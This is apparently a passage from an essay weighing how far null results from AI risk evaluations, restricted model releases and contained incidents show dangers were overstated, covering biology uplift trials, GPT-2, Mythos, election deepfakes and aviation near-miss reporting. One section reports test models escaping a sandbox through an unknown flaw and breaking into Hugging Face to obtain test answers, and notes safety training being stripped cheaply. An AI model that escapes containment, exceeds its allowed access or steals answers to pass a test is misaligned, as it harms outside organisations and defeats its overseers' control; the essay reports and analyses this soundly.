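|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | There was little for the safeguards to prevent |
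| High | Low | The safeguards worked against the methods tried |
| High | High | The safeguards failed |
| Not tested | Low | The model lacked the ability, or the safeguards worked |

Evaluations are evidence of successful mitigation only if the model scores high on dangerous capabilities without safeguards and low with them. Even then, the testers have shown that the safeguards can stop people like themselves, but not that any attacker tried to misuse the model. The gap between the two scores can help researchers estimate averted harm, but only alongside evidence about attackers.

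### Two early studies of biological risk

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest tested two unnamed chatbots from summer 2023 for the research institute RAND. Twelve teams of three people played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write an attack plan. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 to 9.

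Plans written with a chatbot averaged 3.30, and plans written without one averaged 3.52. None was good enough to use. The difference could easily have arisen by chance, and the study had so few teams that it could detect only a large effect. A rough calculation from the published scores gives a 95% range for the chatbots' effect of about -1.2 to +0.8 points. Even a gain of 0.8 points would have left the average plan with multiple flaws. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against a dramatic benefit from these chatbots, but poor evidence against a small one.

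The chatbots also had their safeguards on. One refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet, so the study can't distinguish a lack of ability from successful refusals. Mouton and colleagues later added a team skilled at bypassing safeguards, and it scored highest, at 5.24. They attributed this mainly to the team's careful reading of scientific papers. The team's plan also didn't go through the final expert discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

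OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Participants answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and specialists scored their accuracy out of 10. Experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" and that the gains were too small to be conclusive.

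The experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one. The experts may have gained more because their version did not refuse, or only because experts ask better questions. OpenAI would have had to test both versions on both groups to tell which.

Whether this counts as a null result depends on a statistical choice. Researchers who make many comparisons will find some differences by chance, so OpenAI applied a stricter standard to each one. It acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if total accuracy had been its only measure. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to this correction. Such corrections are normal practice and reduce false alarms, but they also make it easier to miss a real danger, which OpenAI itself noted could be much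 worse.

### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). But a beginner with good written advice may still be unable to do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience.

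The trial lasted eight weeks, from June to August 2025. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that together model the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

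The models ran without safety classifiers, so this was closer to a test of capability than RAND's study was. But switching off classifiers doesn't undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

So few people finished that the main result is not very informative. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. They calculated that, at the success rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Someone undecided between a doubling and no effect should therefore still be about 40% confident in the doubling after learning only that the result was not significant. For a tripling, the figure is about 22%. Both figures should be somewhat lower because the internet group did slightly better than the AI group.

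The AI group did better on other measures. In that group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They chose this analysis after the main result proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely.

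The participants were not expert users of AI. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, partly because people, models and supporting tools will all improve.

### Decisions about biological thresholds

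While the trial was under way, developers grew less confident that their models fell below their own thresholds. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with its higher protections in May 2025. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of o3 to reach its high-risk level for biology. In July, OpenAI placed ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out multi-step research, at that level. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that OpenAI believed the system might meaningfully help novices.

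Anthropic now has separate biology thresholds for known and new weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treats that model as reaching the lower threshold, for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Barnett and Thiergart have the same worry about precursors. The judgement is a null result only for the higher threshold, so it does not mean that Mythos 5.2 was harmless in biology.

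The modest benefit that Hong and colleagues measured in their trial, which included Opus 4, supports a lower estimate of the danger. A sceptic could go further and argue that the trial showed Anthropic's extra protections to be unnecessary. But Anthropic added them because it could not rule out meaningful help to people with a basic scientific background. The trial can't rule that out either, because it had nearly a two-in-three chance of missing a doubling of the odds. Participants could also switch between several companies' models, so the trial did not measure Opus 4 separately.

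### What repeated null results justify

Several null results for the same system should lower concern about it, especially if different teams used different methods. If a dangerous ability exists and each of three independent tests has a 60% chance of finding it, all three will miss it only about 6% of the time (0.4³). But if every team makes the same mistake, such as using testers who are bad at prompting, more tests will add little evidence.

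By this standard, people who thought that GPT-4 posed little biological danger were probably right. Even experts using a version that didn't refuse requests improved only modestly on written questions, and OpenAI noted that information alone isn't enough to create a biological threat. It also found that dangerous information was already easier to find online than it had expected, although bioterrorism remained rare. Mouton and colleagues count 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or about one in 5,800. The main obstacles to such attacks may therefore be something other than access to information. The later decisions about ChatGPT Agent and Opus 5.5 don't refute this view of GPT-4, because they concern much more capable systems.

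Other researchers think the tests themselves are misleading. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, report conversations in which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on work relevant to making dangerous viruses. They conclude that such models could already guide motivated users, and warn that flawed assessments may create a false sense of security. Brent and McKelvey examined what models can write, whereas Hong and colleagues compared what people could do with and without AI. That comparison is closer to the real danger, but its participants may have been less determined than the users Brent and McKelvey have in mind.

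### How the null results travelled

RAND's findings were stated without some of their limits almost immediately. Walsh quotes a conclusion published with the study, that large language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, and points out that this may be an overstatement because the researchers tested only planning. The study itself notes that it did not measure how far the chatbots were from being useful. Some coverage was more careful. DailyAI called it comforting that no team had produced a workable plan, but also quoted Mouton's warning that later models might close the gap.

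The question had practical consequences in 2024, when the US government was considering restricting open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published its report that July. The chapter *Public Safety* stated that no current model, open or closed, offered any uplift on these tasks compared with information on the internet. It cited Mouton and colleagues repeatedly in the surrounding discussion, but not for that sentence.

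The NTIA's statement is stronger than the evidence. RAND had found no significant difference with two chatbots, and OpenAI had found a small gain that might have been due to chance. The NTIA did carry over other caveats, warning that future models might be more dangerous and that earlier evaluations might not cover every open model, and it asked for more research. But RAND had tested chatbots that refused questions, which makes its study a poor guide to open-weight models, whose safety training can be removed. The NTIA's own notes cite researchers who had done this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

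The advocacy group Public Knowledge welcomed the NTIA's recommendation to preserve openness. Its senior policy counsel, Nick Garcia, said that concrete evidence did not support many of the arguments for restrictions. His statement is a fair summary of the NTIA's position, and it is a narrower claim than saying the models were safe.

The link between null results and legislation is weaker. In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047, writing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both statements. Neither quotation names a study, so the politicians were appealing to a lack of evidence,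 but not necessarily to these evaluations.

According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw one another's forecasts and the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues. They also predicted that human-caused outbreaks would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, so they expected the risk to grow much less than the benefit measured in the laboratory.

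### Should rules wait for evidence of harm?

Some people who want AI policy to wait for better evidence still support some government action. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, asks for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy but also supports evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems, before they depart from existing rules. Meta (2024) similarly asked the NTIA to compare open models with existing technology and with closed models, whose weights thieves might steal anyway.

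The best argument against restricting open AI models is that a restriction does harm even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. The NTIA noted that outside researchers use open models to study safety, check developers' claims and build defences against cyberattacks. A government that restricts the models because of a speculative danger gives up some of those benefits, and may target the wrong danger. Null results are relevant to this argument because they are among the few direct measurements of marginal risk.

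Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample, because harms that are new or hard to measure leave little evidence, and AI companies fund much of the research and choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Casper and colleagues also object that five of Bommasani's co-authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose.

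Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with similar calls from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The comparison shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but the same demand would be reasonable if a danger really were exaggerated. Their distinction between "substantive" and "process" regulation is more useful. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, while process rules govern how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

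Process rules take work to follow, though. Registering a model is mostly paperwork, but Hong and colleagues needed 153 paid participants and eight weeks in a laboratory to get one uncertain answer, and developers had released newer models by then. Requiring a trial like that for every release would be a heavy burden, but requiring developers to publish the tests they already run would add little work.

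Both sides want more testing and accept that strict limits need stronger evidence. They disagree about whether governments should compel developers to provide that evidence, and about what to do while it is missing. OpenAI, which would have to follow any such rules, takes the more cautious position on biology. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejects waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong safeguards should be. Deciding what to do while evidence is missing is hardest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, whereas a company can add safeguards to a model on its own servers if later tests find a danger.

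## How AI warnings, restricted releases and contained incidents have been received

OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 each held back a language model for fear of misuse. Experts also warned that AI deception would flood the 2024 elections. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Each time, some people concluded that the danger was exaggerated, but few reasoned as the preparedness paradox describes.

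### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company had in mind, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam.

OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. Many people remember OpenAI as having called the model "too dangerous to release", and The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* puts those words in quotation marks, but they don't appear in the announcement.

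Critics immediately accused OpenAI of hype. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, and others called the decision a publicity stunt. The digital rights group EFF objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The success of the precaution can't explain the earliest criticism, because the precaution had not had time to work.

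OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and said in August that malicious use of the latest version could still change its plans. It released the full model in November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admitting that it could not know about every threat. Researchers working with the company had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger.

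The nine-month delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model probably did not prevent much. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several people reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019. More importantly, anyone has been able to download the full model since November of that year. If the delay had been holding back serious harm, some of it should have appeared afterwards. Most arguments about prevention lack such a comparison, and here it favours the sceptics. The evidence is imperfect because nobody can easily tell which program wrote a spam message. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and the company considered that accuracy too low for the detector to be used alone.

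GPT-2's reputation doesn't seem to have made developers less careful. According to The Decoder, they stopped withholding models and instead tested them, added safeguards and then released them. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was not very useful for GPT-2 because other people could replicate the work so easily, an objection that doesn't depend on whether the danger was real.

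Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, later helped found Anthropic. Looking back on the episode, he still thought governments should monitor AI's progress, but warned against giving them powers that nobody could take back (Willison, 2024).

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Instead, its Project Glasswing programme gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

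Anthropic had much more evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it wrote 181 working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), compared with two by Anthropic's previous model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a step up from earlier models.

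Many security professionals were calmer than politicians. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) appeared six weeks after the announcement. It quotes Isaac Evans, head of the security firm Semgrep, who saw "a real technical advance" but thought the reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its use in practice. Another researcher with early access said that for months, if not years, AI had been finding more bugs than people could deal with, and that the difficulty was checking and fixing them. Neither argument depends on the weeks since the announcement having been quiet. They were not entirely quiet, since Google had just announced that a major crime group had used AI to find an unknown flaw and was planning to exploit it on a large scale.

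In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure the ability to write exploits. On these tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a program that experts had already examined thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

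Sceptics also pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which seemed about as good as Mythos Preview on several tests and whose launch was not followed by a catastrophe. If the two models were equally capable, this would be good evidence that Anthropic had been too cautious. However, Epoch AI found that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. On harder tests, the version that Anthropic restricted was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. The GPT-5.5 launch is therefore some evidence about the danger of slightly weaker models, but not about the effects of releasing Mythos Preview.

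Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, did treat a quiet period with protections in place as proof of hype. When Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use in June, he wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that two months had passed and "the world has not ended". He saw the same routine as with GPT-2, which he summed up as "scare, hype, release".

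Marcus mentioned the new safeguards, writing that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on", but gave them no credit. During the two quiet months he cited, the public had no access to Mythos Preview and Anthropic's partners were using it to repair their software. There was therefore little reason to expect a disaster in those months, whether or not an unrestricted release would have been dangerous. The quiet months don't affect his separate complaint that the alarm raised Anthropic's valuation.

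Reactions like this did not stop governments from taking the danger seriously. Later in June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026) infers in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep these abilities away from attackers. If so, restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders some time but could not protect them for long.

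By November the repairs were making news. Political Wire's *How AI Is Driving Mass Tech Outages* (2026) quotes a Politico report on disruptions at federal agencies and private companies, in which security experts warned that mass outages would become standard. It also cites a Financial Times report that attributed the outages to a rush to make fixes. People notice prevention when it stops their bank's app from working, but they may still come to resent it as excessive, as the participants in the dam experiments did.

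### Deepfakes and the elections of 2024

In January 2024, experts in the World Economic Forum's annual survey ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, a period with many national elections. That month, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. In February, leading AI companies signed the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference, promising to assess their models for risks and improve tools for detecting AI-generated content.

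There was some deception, but less than people had feared. Meta reported at the end of the year that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers had rated. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) examined cases collected by the magazine Wired and found no intent to deceive in half of them. For the deceptive cases, they argued that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. They also thought that misinformation succeeds mainly because people want to believe it, so a larger supply makes less difference than forecasters had assumed.

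Safeguards may have helped a little. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates and other leading politicians in the month before the US election. But many of those requests were probably jokes, and anyone determined to deceive voters could use another image generator or ordinary editing software. Those alternatives did not produce a flood of deceptive images either, so the refusals can't explain most of the gap between the forecast and what happened. The forecast was probably too pessimistic about the effect of AI.

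The accord then expired at the end of 2024, and nobody at the next Munich conference tried to replace it (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). This matches the argument's sequence of a warning, precautions, little harm and then weaker protection. However, Kraus connects the change to a growing interest in AI's opportunities and does not mention the quiet elections as a reason. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, the world lost little when the accord ended.

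### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop them and cut the test off from the internet, except for one route for downloading software. According to the essay *The Courtesy Regime*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that route, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to get the answers to the test.

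The episode lasted four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems. The models obtained passwords and other secrets but did no damage, and the only customer data they touched was five datasets connected with the test. Hugging Face's security team found the intruder and shut it out.

Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July saying that an autonomous AI agent seemed to be responsible, but that the company did not know which model the agent used. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own and gave technical details. Hugging Face published a long timeline on 27 July. No law required either company to disclose anything.

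A break-in leaves much better evidence than a blocked request, but people still found reasons to discount this one. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, some people suspected it was advertising, because it showed how capable an unreleased model was. Some researchers objected to describing the models as "going rogue". In their view, the models had pursued their assigned goal by an unexpected route, and the company had failed to contain its own test. Both criticisms may be right, but neither is a reason to doubt that companies need better containment.

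The disclosure also prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three cases where Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, and two of the three organisations had noticed nothing. Anyone who said in June that no AI model had ever broken out of a test and into a real company would have been wrong, because the April case had happened but had not yet been found.

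As of early August, Google and Meta had reported nothing similar. *The Courtesy Regime* warned against treating their silence as a sign of either safety or concealment. Later that month, CNN reported that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing. In September, *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Companies seem to have become more watchful after the breach. Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, links to a report of new safeguards at OpenAI in August and argues that one big example was enough to make companies supervise their systems. The breach was not the reason for the voluntary scheme that the White House discussed with the leading developers on 4 August, in which the government could examine a model for up to thirty days before release. An executive order had already required that scheme in June.

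Gyges credits closer supervision for the lack of another big incident by late November. This is plausible, but four and a half months is too short to show it. If big incidents happened at random about once a year, there would be about a 69% chance of a gap that long even with no improvement in supervision. If they happened every three months on average, the chance would still be about 22%. Nobody knows the true rate before July, because hardly anyone was looking for them.

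### What sceptics base their case on

Gyges comes closest to arguing from successful mitigation in general. Gyges writes that making AI systems do what people want was supposed to be difficult but perhaps no longer is, "because the work that went into it … worked". Gyges similarly argues that defenders are using AI to find and repair security flaws, that nothing very bad has happened in the six months or so since AI became essential to computer security, and that the world is "probably almost out of the woods" on hacking.

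Gyges recommends watching AI companies the way society watches airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants, and doesn't conclude that the protections were unnecessary. The essay's title is a judgment about the danger that remains while people are paying attention, which could be small even if the danger without supervision were large. A reader who remembers only the title will lose that distinction. The optimism about hacking depends on defenders facing this many flaws only once, which may be wrong if each stronger model can find flaws that the last one missed.

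Other sceptics rely on the failure of earlier alarms. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay that seems to date from about 2023, James Lewis lists predictions of famine, overpopulation and other disasters, "all of which have proven to be wrong". Lewis recognises that dismantling nuclear weapons reduced the risk of nuclear war, but he doesn't ask whether better farming helped prevent famine, or how many more people COVID-19 would have killed without vaccines. Like Mueller's list of alarms, his examples may mix false alarms with dangers that people averted.

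This kind of argument was still common in 2026. The Spectator Australia's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026) presents AI as alarmists' latest subject. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, recalls earlier warnings about technology and says that someone from the industry predicts doom whenever AI drops out of the news.

Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, makes a case about how to regulate AI, not about the preparedness paradox, even though that term became popular during arguments about COVID-19 lockdowns. He argues that AI is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and national security, so governments should rely mainly on existing laws for each field and modify them where necessary. That could be good advice even if AI were very dangerous. Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, accepts that cyberattacks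 and control over information are real dangers.

In *The death of humanity*, the entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026) accuses people who warn about AI of exaggerating because danger makes them important. He claims that they first predicted mass unemployment, then switched to human extinction when the jobs did not disappear. He points out that American unemployment was still only 4.5% in August 2026. This is fair evidence against forecasts of rapid job losses, since no government had taken strong measures to stop companies from replacing workers with AI. It has little bearing on extinction, which would have different causes. A speaker's motives don't determine whether a warning is true either, because a company can profit from a true warning.

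Marcus's later writing contradicts the idea that safety work has succeeded. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that none of the safety research funded by people who fear extinction has produced a working solution to the core problem. He thinks extinction is unlikely for other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing every human. He also argues that AI is already causing harm and that talk of extinction has mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful. Someone who holds this view could easily support stricter rules on current harms.

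"AI as Normal Technology", an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will spread slowly through dangerous fields such as medicine, partly because regulators and cautious organisations hold it back. This sceptical argument depends on mitigation, but the essay still calls for new rules wherever people start using AI in ways that could do serious harm.

Commentators also disagree about what the millennium bug implies. In 2023 the columnist Peggy Noonan urged people to concentrate on AI "as if this is Y2K, only real". She evidently thought the bug had been a false alarm but still wanted more caution about AI, so people who dismiss one past danger don't always dismiss the next. By contrast, *Corporate America's AI Defense Is Starting to Borrow from the 1990s Y2K* (Pethokoukis, 2026) treats the repair effort as something companies are starting to copy.

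### Public concern from 2022 to 2026

The third step of the argument is that support for safety measures will fall after a quiet period. Pollsters have mostly asked about concern, which is only indirect evidence of support. Pew Research Center has the most useful series because it has repeatedly asked whether people feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Survey of US adults | Finding |
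|---|---|
| Pew, December 2022 | 38% more concerned than excited |
| Pew, August 2023 | 52% more concerned than excited |
| Pew, August 2024 | 51% more concerned than excited |
| Pew, June 2025 | 50% more concerned than excited |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64% think AI is developing too fast |

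Concern rose sharply in the months after ChatGPT appeared and then hardly changed for two years. The fall from 52% to 50% could be chance. AI caused no catastrophe in that time, so these figures don't support the view that concern fades quickly without one. But two years may be too short to tell, given that Americans' opinion of the millennium bug had 24 years to change. The question also covers all of AI's effects on daily life, including many that people could already see, so the answers don't measure how people felt about a disaster that had not happened.

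Optimism about the net benefits of AI products did rise between 2022 and 2024, by 10 percentage points in France and Germany and 4 points in the United States, according to Ipsos polls cited by Kraus. People may simply have found the products useful. They can expect more benefits from AI and remain just as worried about its dangers.

The polls from 2026 can't extend the Pew series because they asked different questions. In the AP-NORC poll, majorities of both parties said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% of adults said it was developing too slowly. This is strong evidence that people were concerned in late 2026, but not that concern had risen since 2025.

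There were also prominent AI incidents and warnings that year. The Quinnipiac poll came two months after the Hugging Face breach and in the same month as Jacob Coxon's widely publicised resignation. Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. His post, reproduced in Marcus's article, had 37.2 million views. By late November, Gyges had the impression that everyone had started worrying about the end of the world in the previous week or two.

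So many events happened so close together that the polls can't show whether the breach, the resignations or the outages affected public opinion most. They also can't show how opinion would have changed in a year without these events.

### Governments changed direction before the public did

Governments paid less attention to safety while public concern stayed level. Kraus points out that the word "safety" does not appear in the G7's June 2025 statement on AI. Two years earlier, the G7 had written a code of conduct that asked developers to test for biological threats and other dangers. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI, and the US Congress considered banning most state AI laws without passing national ones to replace them.

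A new name does not always mean weaker protection. The British institute said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, but it kept testing models for dangerous abilities after its name changed and evaluated Mythos Preview a year later. American states also continued to pass AI laws.

Kraus attributes the change of emphasis mainly to the Trump administration's influence, competition between countries, pressure from industry, and AI's growing record of success in revenue, productivity and military uses. A politician impressed by those benefits may worry less about the risks, but that is different from deciding that successful safeguards show the risks were imaginary.

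France's change of position supports the explanation based on industry. In 2022 France proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models, but by late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, ChatGPT appeared and the French company Mistral raised 105 million euros. A Mistral co-founder who had been a French minister warned that the law could kill the company. Trump was not yet back in office, and powerful chatbots had been public for only a year, so neither his influence nor a long safe record can explain the change.

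In 2026, a developer's evidence about what its model could do was enough to renew the US government's interest in AI safety, without a catastrophe. By early May, the White House was considering rules on how developers release new models, after Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview and two months before the breach at Hugging Face. But the review scheme that followed was voluntary, and Lind quotes a September post in which Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and to deal with abuses through the existing courts.

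## Recording near misses and blocked attempts

The public learned about the Hugging Face breach because two companies chose to describe it. Airlines once handled near misses in the same haphazard way, until a crash in 1974 led the US government to start collecting reports of them.

### How aviation collects its narrow escapes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

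The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting programme in 1975. The programme received no reports in its first six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that a system could work only if someone other than the FAA received the information. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took on the job, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

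Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators can file reports. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports.

The FAA pays for the system and offers limited immunity to people who use it. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if the breach was accidental, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* notes that the immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. It also explains what happens to each report:

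1. Two analysts with aviation experience read it within five working days and decide how urgent it is.
2. If it describes a continuing hazard, they send an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix the problem.
3. They combine reports of the same event and choose some for closer study. They may phone the person who wrote the report.
4. They remove anything that could identify the person and destroy the original. The anonymous version of a fully analysed report goes into a public database, although the FAA puts the share of reports that get this far at under 20%.

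By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and sent more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. One alert in 2023 concerned a stretch of pavement at Los Angeles airport that pilots could mistake for part of a taxiway. The airport replied that the area met the required standards, but that the painted X warning pilots away might be hard to see in bad weather. It promised to repaint the X, make it larger and move it closer to the runway edge.

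Nobody crashed there, so without the report an outsider would have seen only another safe year at a large airport. The alert and the reply show that pilots faced a hazard, somebody noticed it, and the airport agreed to address it.

### What the reports cannot show

ASRS received 65,656 reports in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. Walsh reports in *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* that NASA welcomed the increase as a sign that people were taking part in safety. A simpler explanation is that the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic in 2020. The total for 2019 was 107,879, slightly more than in 2023. Neither explanation shows whether flying had become more or less dangerous.

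The FAA advises against using the reports to work out trends, because many people who could report don't, and some groups are more willing to report than others. Suppose people report 10% of 1,000 incidents one year and 20% of 600 incidents the next. Reports would rise from 100 to 120 even though incidents fell by 40%. NASA also doesn't check whether the reports are accurate.

A report also cannot prove that harm would have followed. NASA writes that the accidents its system has prevented "are unknowable". The misunderstood clearance at Dulles is a rare exception, because a second crew made the same mistake and died. A pilot who reports a confusing sign, by contrast, may have been in very little danger.

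The nuclear industry has a public severity scale, which ASRS lacks. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from 0, for events with no safety significance, to 7, for major accidents such as Chernobyl. An event can rate highly without injuries or a release of radiation, because ratings also depend on how many layers of protection failed. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain released no radioactivity but was rated 3 because it disabled safety systems. The public can see from a rating how close an event came to being an accident. A rating doesn't show how often such events happen either, since it applies to only one event.

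### AI incident databases and companies' own reports

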